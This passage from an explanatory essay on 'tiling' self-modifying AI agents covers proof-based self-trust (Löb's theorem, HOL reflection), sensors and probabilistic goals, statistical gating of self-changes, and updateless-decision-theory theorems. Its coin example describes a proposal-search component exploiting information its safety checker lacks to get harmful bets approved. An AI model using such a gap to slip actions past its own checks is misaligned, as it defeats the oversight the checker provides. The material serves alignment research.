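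Kumar and others had already defined a copy of HOL inside HOL and proved, in the outer version, that whatever the inner version proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that fits the inner version's axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar linked the two versions. Given a statement φ, their software constructs a model in which φ means the same thing inside and outside, and formally proves that the meanings match. It can then prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The core automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

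Gödel's theorem means that outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks, in this case that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinity so large that standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove it exists. In outer HOL, one such assumption justifies trusting inner HOL once, much as stronger axioms let a parent trust a weaker successor.

To allow trust across repeated replacements, Fallenstein and Kumar used a method they call model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. They wanted updates to be able to change even the replacement mechanism and proof checker, rather than requiring every new version to keep them. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals.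 The system accepts a new version v only with a proof that C(t) → Safe(t, v) for every t.

The software can prove that if such a proof exists, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for every t. Trusting the proof costs one extra cardinal. But a new version has one fewer update to survive, so the two changes cancel:

1. Suppose we want to show that the initial system is safe for three updates, and we assume C(3).
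2. After the first update, the new version has to be safe for the remaining two.
3. The new version came with a proof, so C(3) implies that it is safe for two updates.
4. So if the initial system itself behaves safely until its first update, it is safe for three updates.

The argument works for any number in place of three. It therefore gives the initial system the same kind of proof that it requires from its replacements, and each replacement can use the same argument about later ones. The number t corresponds to κ, and the used-up update corresponds to the successor's later start.

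Guaranteeing safety for every number of updates still requires assuming C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this is possible if a Mahlo cardinal exists. That is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal, but set theorists often make it.

They had automated the proof of the trust principle but had not built a system that replaces itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the project was partly meant to reveal engineering problems that the mathematics might hide. The most important one came from HOL's polymorphism, its ability to state one theorem about objects of any type. MIRI said the next goal was to develop toy agents that reason with model polymorphism. A reviewer of the paper for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was unsure whether to count model polymorphism as one of its contributions. MIRI replied that Kumar's work on the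 theorem prover had been the main reason for selecting the paper.

Kumar's team later tried to build such an agent in Botworld, a simple simulated world, and to prove a theorem about several steps of self-modification. Kumar, by then at DeepMind, told Creighton (2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*) that the theorem was, in retrospect, a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof and a prototype would take, but Kumar didn't report finishing either.

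Amin argues that progress in formal verification and language models justifies returning to programs that modify themselves with proofs attached. Faster proof writing would help with the engineering, but the system would still need the cardinals or some other assumption that it can't prove.

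## Successors that learn facts their parent did not know

A parent often has a good reason to build a successor that can observe things it can't, such as a probe that lands on another planet. The agents described so far have no such reason, because they know their world completely. In the later chapters of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let successors discover new facts. The parent can still license its successor with an argument like the earlier ones if the world is deterministic and the sensors are reliable. That argument fails when the successor acts on probabilities, and the paper offers only a stopgap for this case.

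### A sensor adds premises

Suppose a lamp next to the registers is either green or red. The two numbers must still add up to 8, but their product must be 12 if the lamp is green and 15 if it is red. So the right answer is 2 and 6 if the lamp is green and 3 and 5 if it is red, and a wrong answer still costs $1000. A1 can't see the lamp, but it can build an A0 with a light sensor.

A1's old argument assumed that A0 takes an action only if A0's axioms prove that the action achieves the goal, which is no longer true. When the sensor reads red and A0 writes 3 and 5, A0 relies on its axioms plus the premise that the lamp is red. The axioms alone don't settle the lamp's color, so they don't prove that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal. A0's soundness schema doesn't help, because it covers only what follows from the axioms.

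A1 could think of A0 as an agent that gains one axiom from the reading. But A1 has to decide before the reading whether to build A0, when it doesn't know whether the new axiom will be "the lamp is green" or "the lamp is red", and one of these is false.

### Putting the reading into the theorem

The direct repair leaves A0's axioms alone and changes the theorem that A0 has to prove. Let s be a possible reading and s̄ the sentence "the sensor reads s". When the sensor reads s, A0 follows the rule

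b̄ ⇒ A0 ⊩ ((s̄ ∧ b̄) → (∅ ∨ G))

On a red reading, A0 may write 3 and 5 if it has proved "if the sensor reads red and I write 3 and 5, the outcome is the fallback or the goal". This does follow from the axioms, provided that they describe the sensor and imply that it reads red only when the lamp is red. A1 can now reason much as before:

1. ∀s ∀b: (s̄ ∧ b̄) → □0⌜(s̄ ∧ b̄) → (∅ ∨ G)⌝. Whatever the reading, A0 acts only on a proof that takes the reading into account. A1 gets this from A0's program.
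2. ∀s ∀b: □0⌜(s̄ ∧ b̄) → (∅ ∨ G)⌝ → ((s̄ ∧ b̄) → (∅ ∨ G)). What A0's axioms prove about readings and actions is true.
3. ∀s ∀b: (s̄ ∧ b̄) → (∅ ∨ G). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. ∀b: b̄ → (∅ ∨ G). The sensor always gives some reading, so line 3 covers every case.

Adding sensors doesn't lengthen A1's proof, because A1 proves one statement that begins "for every reading". The proof has the same four lines for one sensor as for twenty. For the same reason, the number of possible actions didn't lengthen A1's earlier argument. A parent that checked A0's behavior separately for each joint reading would soon run out of time, since each extra sensor with two readings doubles the number of cases, and twenty such sensors have 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million.

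The main drawback is that A0 can never believe unconditionally that the lamp is red. All its conclusions about the lamp have the form "if the sensor reads red, then ...", and after a year of work the "if" has to cover a year of sensor records. The rule also depends on a fixed list of sensors. If A0 builds a thermometer and plugs it in, A0 can't act on the thermometer's readings because the rule doesn't mention them. A designer could write a new clause for each new kind of sensor, but under the naturalistic principle a sensor is another part of the environment, and building one should need no special clause.

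### Proving that the successor's beliefs are true

A1 would prefer a more general argument that whatever A0 believes about the environment is true, because A0 starts from true axioms, its sensors add only true premises, and its rules of inference preserve truth. This argument would also cover a thermometer that A0 hasn't built yet, as long as A0 attaches only sensors that it has proved reliable.

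The difficulty is the word "true". A1 can avoid it for a single known sentence by claiming that the lamp is red, instead of claiming that "the lamp is red" is true. But A1 can't list every sentence that A0's sensors might add, so it needs a formula that means "the sentence with code x is true". Arithmetic has a formula for "provable", but Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that it has none for the truth of its own sentences. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be a contradiction because it would be true exactly if it were not true.

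Set theory offers a way around this because it can treat the whole environment as one object. Let τ (tau, for "territory") be a set representing the registers, the lamp, A0 itself and the relations between them. Set theory can then define τ ⊨ ⌜φ⌝, read "φ is true of τ", starting from the simplest sentences. "The lamp is red" is true of τ if the lamp is in τ's set of red things. "A and B" is true of τ if both A and B are, and "everything is red" is true of τ if every object in τ is in that set. Set theory also proves that the rules of logic never lead from sentences that are true of τ to one that is false of it.

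With these tools, A1 can prove a trust lemma about A0:

Ā0 → ∀φ: (τ ⊨ ⌜A0 ⊩ φ⌝) → (τ ⊨ ⌜φ⌝)

If A1 builds A0, then every sentence φ about the environment is true if A0 believes it. In particular, if A0 believes that writing 3 and 5 will achieve the goal, then writing them will achieve it. A1 doesn't need to mention the lamp or predict what the sensor will read.

The lemma, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write it, also distinguishes A1's way of expressing φ from A0's. A0 might record the lamp's color as a bit in memory, where 1 means red. A1 has to match that bit to its own sentence "the lamp is red".

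Using set theory brings back the chain of ever weaker theories. A0 only needs to reason about things in τ, but A1 needs all of set theory to reason about A0. To trust A1 in the same way, A2 has to find a structure in which A1's beliefs, which now include the axioms of set theory, are true. The existence of such a structure would imply that set theory is consistent, and set theory can't prove its own consistency. So A2 needs a stronger theory than A1, and A3 needs a stronger one still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that the unspecified number κ could probably fix this too, with every agent using the same version of set theory, but they didn't write out a proof.

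Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, would avoid set theory. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the universe can have at most 2<sup>10<sup>124</sup></sup> states over the next trillion years, so an agent needs only a theory about a finite world. Such a theory is consistent, and a long enough calculation would settle every question in it. Hibbard points out that the theory can't express its own consistency, because it can represent the code numbers of only finitely many proofs, and he concludes that the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

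To license A0 without tracing its program, A1 has to conclude that whatever A0 proves is true. It can't do so in the finite theory, which has no way to talk about all of A0's possible proofs. A designer can see from outside that the theory is sound, but this doesn't help A1. The decision procedure doesn't help much either because, as Hibbard acknowledges, a real agent may not have the resources to run it.

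The trust lemma also requires perfect sensors. Suppose the light sensor gives the wrong color once in a million readings. Then A1 can't prove that A0's beliefs about the lamp are true, so it can't reach the conclusion at all, even though the sensor is almost always right. A0 could instead believe only that the sensor reads red, but from that it can't prove that 3 and 5 is the right answer. A0 therefore has to be able to act on what is probably true.

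### A coin that only one part of the agent has seen

A probabilistic version of the rule replaces the goal G with "the expected payoff is above $20", and an agent may take an action only after proving this about it. A bet on a fair coin that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails has an expected payoff of $30, so the rule permits it. If the agent then learns that the coin has landed tails, the expected payoff falls to $10 and the rule forbids the bet.

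If A0 has proved that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, no further premise can invalidate the proof. Deduction from axioms is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Expected payoffs, however, can go up or down with each new fact.

This property let A1 ignore how A0 searched for proofs and examine only the checker. The search might have had information that the checker lacked, but that information could not make the conclusion of a valid proof from true premises false. At worst, the search could fail to output a good proof, which would leave A0 with the fallback.

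Now suppose the search has observed the coin, the checker hasn't, and the search proposes the bet only when the coin has landed tails. Each time, the checker calculates an expected payoff of $30 and approves the bet, but the agent gets $10. Over 1,000 flips, the agent will make about 500 bets and collect about $5,000, while the checker's expected payoffs will total about $15,000. Higher stakes can make the results much worse. If the bet pays $1,050 on heads and loses $1,000 on tails, its expected payoff is $25, so the checker approves it and the agent loses $1,000 every time it bets.

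The checker's arithmetic is correct given its information, but it goes wrong by ignoring that the search proposed the bet. If its information included the fact that the search proposes the bet only on tails, it could infer from the proposal that the coin had landed tails. But that inference requires a model of how the search works, which the separate checker was meant to make unnecessary.

### Looking before acting

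Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's stopgap forbids the agent to act until it has observed every variable that affects the payoff. A0 has to look at the coin before betting. If it sees heads, the bet is worth $50 and the rule permits it. If it sees tails, the bet is worth $10 and the rule forbids it. The checker now has the same information about the coin as the search, so A1 can prove that any bet A0 makes is worth more than $20, however the coin lands. The argument works the same way as the one about the lamp.

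The stopgap works by removing the uncertainty that probabilities were brought in to handle. An agent that follows it can't bet on a future coin flip or insure a house against next year's fires, because it can't yet observe the outcomes. Someone also has to list the variables that matter, and the search can exploit any variable they leave out.

The formalism doesn't let the agent assign a probability to something it hasn't yet observed. Suppose the agent gave a variable the value 0.7, for a 70% chance of heads, and then saw heads and gave it the value 1. Its theory would imply that 0.7 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove that any action is worth more than $20. In the 2013 version, the variable therefore has no value until the agent observes one.

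The abstract, as Yudkowsky posted it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls the extension to expected utility "very crude". In the comments, he wrote that the paper didn't even partially solve the problem of probabilistic agents, which he considered more important than the Löbian one.

### Why $20 is a poor goal

The threshold can also make an agent worse off for looking at the coin. Suppose refusing the original bet pays nothing. An agent that bets without looking earns $30 on average. An agent that has to look first bets only if the coin came up heads, because the $10 it would earn on tails is below the threshold. It earns $50 half the time and nothing the other half, or $25 on average.

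Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a more extreme example, in which an agent must achieve an expected utility of at least 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The agent finds an action worth 10<sup>16</sup>, five times what it needs. A sensible agent would take it. But the criterion is equally satisfied if the agent picks at random from these options:

| What the agent does | Probability | Utility | Contribution to the average |
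|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the good action | 30% | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Does nothing | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys as much value as the good action creates | 10% | −10<sup>16</sup> | −1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

The total is exactly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the agent may take a 10% risk of an enormous loss for no benefit. A proof that an action achieved the yes-or-no goal G ruled out disasters that violated G, but in an average, a large enough success can offset a disaster.

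Raising the threshold to 10<sup>16</sup> would rule out this mixture, but only because the designer now knows what the best available action is worth. If the threshold is higher than anything the agent can achieve, the agent will do nothing. A parent has the same difficulty setting a threshold for its successor. It would need to know how well the successor could do, but it wanted a successor that could find plans the parent hadn't thought of.

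A satisficer is an agent that accepts anything above a threshold. According to *Embedded Agency*, as of 2019 the results about trusting a successor without predicting it applied only to satisficers and other limited kinds of decision-makers.

### What a proof about the world depends on

Hibbard also doubts that proofs are much use to an agent that has to learn about its environment. Because the agent sees only part of the world, it has to infer the rest starting from prior probabilities, which it assigns before it has any evidence, and Hibbard considers the choice of these arbitrary. It also has to assume that its memory is uncorrupted, and the laws of physics it uses may be wrong. A valid proof from such assumptions is no more reliable than the assumptions, so Hibbard considers it no more reliable than an ordinary statistical estimate. He adds that proofs only appear to give certainty and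 make reasoning too slow for intelligent behavior, and he notes that AI began to succeed when researchers turned from logic to statistical learning.

The complaint about speed has weakened more than the others, because systems built by statistical learning now write long formal proofs, as Axiom's agents did for the classification of finite simple groups. An AI doesn't have to think in formal logic to produce a proof that a simple program can check.

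The complaint about reliability is correct, and MIRI had already conceded much of it. Luke Muehlhauser's post for MIRI, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), takes its examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring large numbers. But nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. In 2007 researchers published a "provably secure" signature scheme, and others broke it two years later. The four-page proof of one of its theorems contained an error.

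The tiling work's argument for proof concerns how risk grows with the number of rewrites, not how large it is at the start. In a 2005 mailing list comment quoted by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted that an axiomatic system might be inconsistent. But if it is consistent, he wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because "There are no independent sources of failure."

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent's axioms are false in some way that leads to disaster. If the agent proves every rewrite safe from those same axioms, and nothing else can go wrong, it has a 95% chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 95% chance of surviving a thousand. Compare an agent that tests each rewrite and has an independent 0.1% chance of missing a fatal flaw:

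| Number of rewrites | Chance of survival with proofs | Chance of survival with tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 51 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 37% |

Tests are the better choice for an agent that will rewrite itself only a few dozen times. In the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, however, Yudkowsky gave the aim as "a billion successive self-modifications" without a significant independent risk at each one. Hibbard's objection applies to the 5%, which proofs cannot reduce, but not to the difference between the columns.

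The calculation, however, assumes that every proof uses the same axioms. An agent with sensors keeps adding new premises, each of which can be false independently of the others. If each reading has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand readings are all correct is about 37%, the same as for the agent that relies on tests. Yudkowsky's argument was about changes to a program on a chip, where a rewrite doesn't usually depend on new facts about the outside world, so it gives much less support to proofs about lamps.

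False readings can also do more harm to an agent that relies on proof than to one that relies on probabilities. Suppose A0's axioms imply that the lamp never changes color, and the sensor reads red at noon and green a minute later. If A0 believes both readings, its beliefs contradict each other, so it can prove that any action achieves the goal. An agent that assigns probabilities would only become less sure of the lamp's color. This fits Hibbard's description of proof-based designs as more brittle than designs that maximize utility.

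Memory errors are a less serious problem for the argument. They can occur at every rewrite, as Hibbard says, but engineers can make them extremely rare by storing redundant copies. If the chance of an uncorrected error is one in 10<sup>15</sup> per rewrite, the chance of at least one in a billion rewrites is about one in a million.

### Keeping the total risk down without proofs

Hibbard instead proposes estimating the risk and keeping it small. In his design, an AI first learns a model of the world without acting, and its designers let it act only when the estimated error in the model is low enough. But the estimate also depends on prior probabilities, so his objection applies to it too. The design would still need some way to keep small risks from accumulating.

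One commenter under the 2013 announcement observed that the risk at each step doesn't have to be zero. If the chances of failure are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to less than 2%. Another commenter asked what would make the chances fall so fast. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) supplies a mechanism by demanding stronger evidence for each successive change.

The system starts with a total error budget, say 5%. The first test of a proposed change may use half of the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the kth test 1/(k(k + 1)). These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are. In each test, the system compares the changed version with the current one on fresh data. It requires enough evidence for adoption that a change that brings no improvement would pass with a probability no higher than that test's share of the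 budget. The chance that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, even if it runs forever.

The number of comparisons needed grows surprisingly slowly from one test to the next. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the system should have a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 0.02. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple version of the test, about 59,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 335,000 for the billionth, less than six times as many.

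A simulation also showed what happens without a budget. In each of 2,000 runs, a program for numerical integration received 40 proposed changes to its settings and adopted every change that passed a quick check on eight tasks. At one accuracy setting, in 76.5% of the runs, the program adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. Some of these changes were harmless because they had no effect.

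So an agent can keep the risk from accumulating without proving that each rewrite is safe. But the guarantee covers only the average score on a fixed kind of test, and a change can raise the average while making a rare catastrophe more likely. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that statistical guarantees fail when circumstances change, unless every case comes independently from the same source. A commenter replied that not all statistical tests need this assumption. Wu and colleagues allow other ways of sampling, but require a separate argument that the test remains valid.

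Their system also can't modify the code that runs the tests, controls access to the data and tracks the budget. A change to that code would need its own justification, which the tests don't provide. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could replace its own checker under the same rule it uses for everything else.

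## Expected-utility agents that have no reason to change themselves

An agent might also keep its checker because it sees nothing to gain by replacing it. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, builds on this idea. It keeps the word "tile" but drops the rule that an agent may act only on proof. In the paper, a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time.

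The definition of trust splits an agent into moments, one for each decision. The agent at one moment trusts itself at another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify what it does at the other. This trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent that would never alter its goal might still want a faster search. An agent's properties tile if its earlier moments trust its later ones.

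| | 2013 agents | 2025 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for tiling | The parent may build a successor like itself | The agent doesn't prefer to become something else |
| Grounds for acting | A proof from the axioms | The highest expected utility, by the agent's own probabilities |
| Goal | A named yes-or-no condition, G | Any utility function |
| Default when there is no proof | The fallback, ∅ | None; doing nothing is one more action to evaluate |
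| What the agent trusts | A separate, perhaps more capable agent | The same agent, facing another observation |

Neither kind of tiling implies the other. A2 may build an agent like itself, but it has no reason to prefer that to building an endless loop. An expected-utility agent may strongly prefer to stay as it is without being able to prove anything about the results.

Replacing G with expected utility doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle if the agent still needs a proof to act. Soares's 2014 agents compare expected utilities, but a parent agent still has to prove that its successor's theory is sound.

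### Deciding as if in advance

Many agents would want to change how they decide, because their later selves will know more and make choices that their earlier selves would regret. The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows how this can happen. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

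Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only costs $10, so an agent that updates its probabilities on what it sees will refuse. Its way of deciding doesn't tile, because before the flip it would have accepted an offer to be rewritten as an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), avoids this conflict. After an observation, a UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to doing in that case, judged by the probabilities it had before observing anything. It therefore pays the $10. It still responds to its observations, because it can commit in advance to do one thing on heads and another on tails. But it judges every choice by the same prior probabilities, unlike the agent whose search took into account a coin flip that its checker did not.

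Intuitively, an agent that never regrets its earlier commitments should have no reason to rewrite itself, but Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT.

Dai's theory has two versions. A policy π assigns an action to each possible observation, and E[u | π(o) = a] is the utility the agent expects if it responds to observation o with action a.

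- **UDT 1.0** chooses one action at a time. On observing o, it takes the action a with the highest E[u | π(o) = a].
- **UDT 1.1** chooses the whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility.

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter twice asks an agent to press a red or a green button. In between, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of its first press, but the agent always knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and presses green twice. But suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time. Then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red.

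### A rewrite and its imitation

Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with an imitation that looks identical from outside. If the action is a robot changing its own circuits with a soldering iron, the imitation is the robot pretending to solder. The real action also forces the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. In the model, rewrites always work, and the agent knows exactly which responses each one will force.

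Any policy that includes rewrites therefore has an equivalent without them. One replaces each rewrite with its imitation and puts the forced responses directly into the policy, repeating the process if those responses are also rewrites. The result is called the effective policy. It has the same outward behavior as the original, but the agent never modifies itself. (The model excludes decision problems in which this process would run forever or give different answers depending on the order of the replacements.)

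The theorem also assumes fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent's rewards and punishments may depend on what it does but not on how it thinks. For example, an environment may penalize agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise pay a million dollars to any agent that stopped using UDT.

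The first theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewrites. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes rewrites, and form its effective policy.
2. The effective policy contains no rewrites, so it is its own effective policy.
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.

Under fairness, every policy with rewrites thus has an alternative without them that is exactly as good, so rewriting is never strictly better. If both policies are among the best available, the agent might choose either, so a designer who wanted it never to rewrite itself would have to add a rule for breaking ties.

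Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because it involves nothing like trust. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses all its actions in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on its judgment at another time, whereas the Vingean principle requires trust in choices that the agent can't yet predict. Real agents can't work this way. A chess program, for example, would have to choose its reply to every possible position before making its first move.

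### Trust between separate decisions

A UDT 1.0 agent chooses each response separately and is uncertain about the others, so it can trust or distrust its other choices, and it may have good reason to distrust them. Suppose the agent in the button experiment can press green and rewrite itself to press green on the second occasion. This option is worth $10, while its best action without a rewrite is worth $4, so it strictly prefers to rewrite itself. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a similar problem, in which an agent's successive selves keep punishing one another in a stable pattern.

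The second theorem excludes such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then every action in that policy, judged separately, is at least as good as the action the agent takes. The button experiment violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the best policy, but green judged separately is worth less than red.

Under fairness and this coordination assumption, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a rewrite. Suppose it strictly preferred a rewrite on some observation and so chose it. By fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. By coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation is then at least as good as the rewrite. But the effective policy contains no rewrites, so that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the strict preference.

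The result depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it regards its own choices as good, not because it has examined how it makes them. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this explains little about how an agent can come to trust itself.

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. The theorem needs five assumptions. One of them uses "argmax", which means the option with the highest value rather than the value itself.

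| Assumption | What it takes for granted | In the button experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite forces one response, to one other observation, and that response is not a rewrite | The agent may force itself to press green the second time |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as its imitation if the agent was going to make the forced response anyway | The rewrite is worth $10, like any other way of pressing green twice |
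| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent's second action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair, it expects at least the value of the best pair | It expects at least $10, even before working out that the second button should be green |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the best second action, judged separately, is the one in the best pair | It doesn't expect to prefer red the second time |
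| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility | It knows how it will choose the second button, but not which one |

The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth exactly as much as a certain pair of actions, namely its imitation now and the forced response later.
2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair.
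3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the agent's best action now, given that its later action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, "whichever one belongs to the best pair" can be replaced by "whichever one is best judged separately".
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose its later action this way. The condition therefore tells it nothing new, and the rewrite is worth no more than its best ordinary action.

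This agent never has to predict which button it will press the second time, so the theorem comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they think it almost violates the principle.

The assumption also allows an agent to overestimate how good its future choices will be. Such an agent would turn down a rewrite that would help it. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent sees no reason to change itself, though one may exist.

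The restriction to one forced response is severe too. Demski and colleagues think they can relax it considerably. They don't think they can remove it completely if the agent has to learn from experience, because the agent can't observe all the effects of a permanent change in finite time.

Treating rewrites as a special class of action also resembles the split rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected. The resemblance is partial because the 2025 agent evaluates every action, including rewrites, by expected utility, but someone still has to list the rewrites and their effects. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. That fits the naturalistic principle better, since a robot can damage its own processor by walking into a wall.

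### Agents that make mistakes about themselves

The 2013 agents were meant to build successors better than themselves. The 2025 theorems are of little use to an agent with that aim, because they assume the agent always finds the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent would gain nothing from a faster search, so it unsurprisingly has no reason to change itself.

Demski and colleagues hope to extend the theorems to agents with limited computing power by using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. But this creates a problem for UDT, which judges every choice by the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because they form before it has done much computation.

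Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want with another version of counterfactual mugging. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, UDT uses them and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the evidence and pays regardless. A limited agent should treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to achieve this.

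Ed, a mathematics PhD student who publishes alignment research under that name, takes up the problem in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. The paper's first result is simple and correct. Suppose the agent in the button experiment is only 90% sure that it will correctly identify the second button in the best pair. It then expects $9 from pressing green now, $1 less than faith in joint argmax requires. If the other assumptions hold exactly, it can value a rewrite at most $1 more than staying as it is. In general, an error of size ε in this assumption can make the agent prefer changing itself by at most ε, because the other steps in the proof don't magnify the error.

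An agent that repeatedly faces the same decision might reduce the error by learning, and Ed gives conditions under which the average error shrinks to zero. But several of the later theorems also assume that the agent's truly best action is not a rewrite, which is close to what they are supposed to show. They mainly add that the agent's estimates will come to reflect this.

A final version drops that assumption and instead requires the agent to explore every combination of an ordinary action now and a response later infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent never has to carry out a real rewrite because, by fairness, it can learn the rewrite's value by performing the imitation and then making the forced response.

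This suits a game with small stakes but not one where disasters are possible. Suppose one of the combinations writes 3 and 5 in the registers, and the agent tries it on every round whose number is a perfect square. In the first million rounds, the agent will try it 1,000 times and lose $1 million. The average loss is $1 a round and keeps falling, so the theorem allows this behavior. But if the combination destroyed the agent, the agent could not continue after the first try.

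### Why they left proofs behind

The proof-based approach met its main difficulty in Löb's theorem, and Demski and colleagues credit the mathematician Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. To see why, replace "T proves φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 90%". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would then be that an agent can prove "if I give φ at least 90%, then φ" only when it can prove φ. But take the false sentence 0 = 1 and an agent that can reason about its own probabilities:

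1. The agent proves that 0 is not equal to 1, so it can prove that it gives this at least 99%.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 at most 1%.
3. "I give 0 = 1 at least 90%" is therefore provably false, so the agent proves "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90%, then 0 = 1".

A consistent agent can do all this without proving that 0 = 1, so the counterpart of Löb's theorem fails. PA can't make the corresponding argument at step 2, because it can't prove that its own theorems never conflict.

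The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails at the step that uses positive introspection. If the agent assigns φ a probability of at least 90%, it can be nearly certain only that it assigns φ a probability above, say, 89.99%. The gap can be arbitrarily small but not zero, and the proof requires it to be zero.

This removes an obstacle to self-trust but doesn't give the agent a reason to trust itself. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky cautioned that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The definition of truth he announced there also runs into a version of the procrastination paradox. The 2025 theorems don't derive trust from Armstrong's observation either. They assume the agent has faith in joint argmax, which takes over the role that the soundness schema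 had for A1.

Demski has since said that he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. The unspecified number κ may be one thing he found suspicious. He also thinks that expected utility better describes how agents behave and that it is a mistake to demand a proof of safety for every action. He would rather prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties, prove that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

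The lamp example supports his complaint about proving each action safe. A rare sensor error stopped A1 from licensing A0, whereas an expected-utility agent would just allow for the error.

### Stability without a guarantee about outcomes

The old rule was strict, but it supported a conclusion about the world. If A1's axioms are true, anyone who accepts them can conclude that the registers will stay untouched or hold 2 and 6. Demski and colleagues' theorems show only that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, and they hold for any utility function. If a programmer reverses a sign, so that the agent values a loss of $1000 as a gain, the agent will write 3 and 5 and still not prefer to modify itself.

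Even with the right utility function, the agent may take risks that A0 would refuse, such as a guess with a 99% chance of earning $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1000. If it makes 100 such independent guesses, it has about a 63% chance of losing $1000 at least once. The agent foresees this but has no reason to make itself more cautious. Designers can make it refuse such guesses by increasing the penalty for a loss, but its caution then depends on the size of that penalty and the accuracy of its probabilities.

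A mistake in G or ∅ could also make the 2013 guarantee worthless, so designers still had to say what they wanted. But once they had, the 2013 rule applied it to every action. In the approach Demski prefers, a tiling theorem shows only that a safe system will stay safe, and a separate argument has to show that it is safe in the first place.

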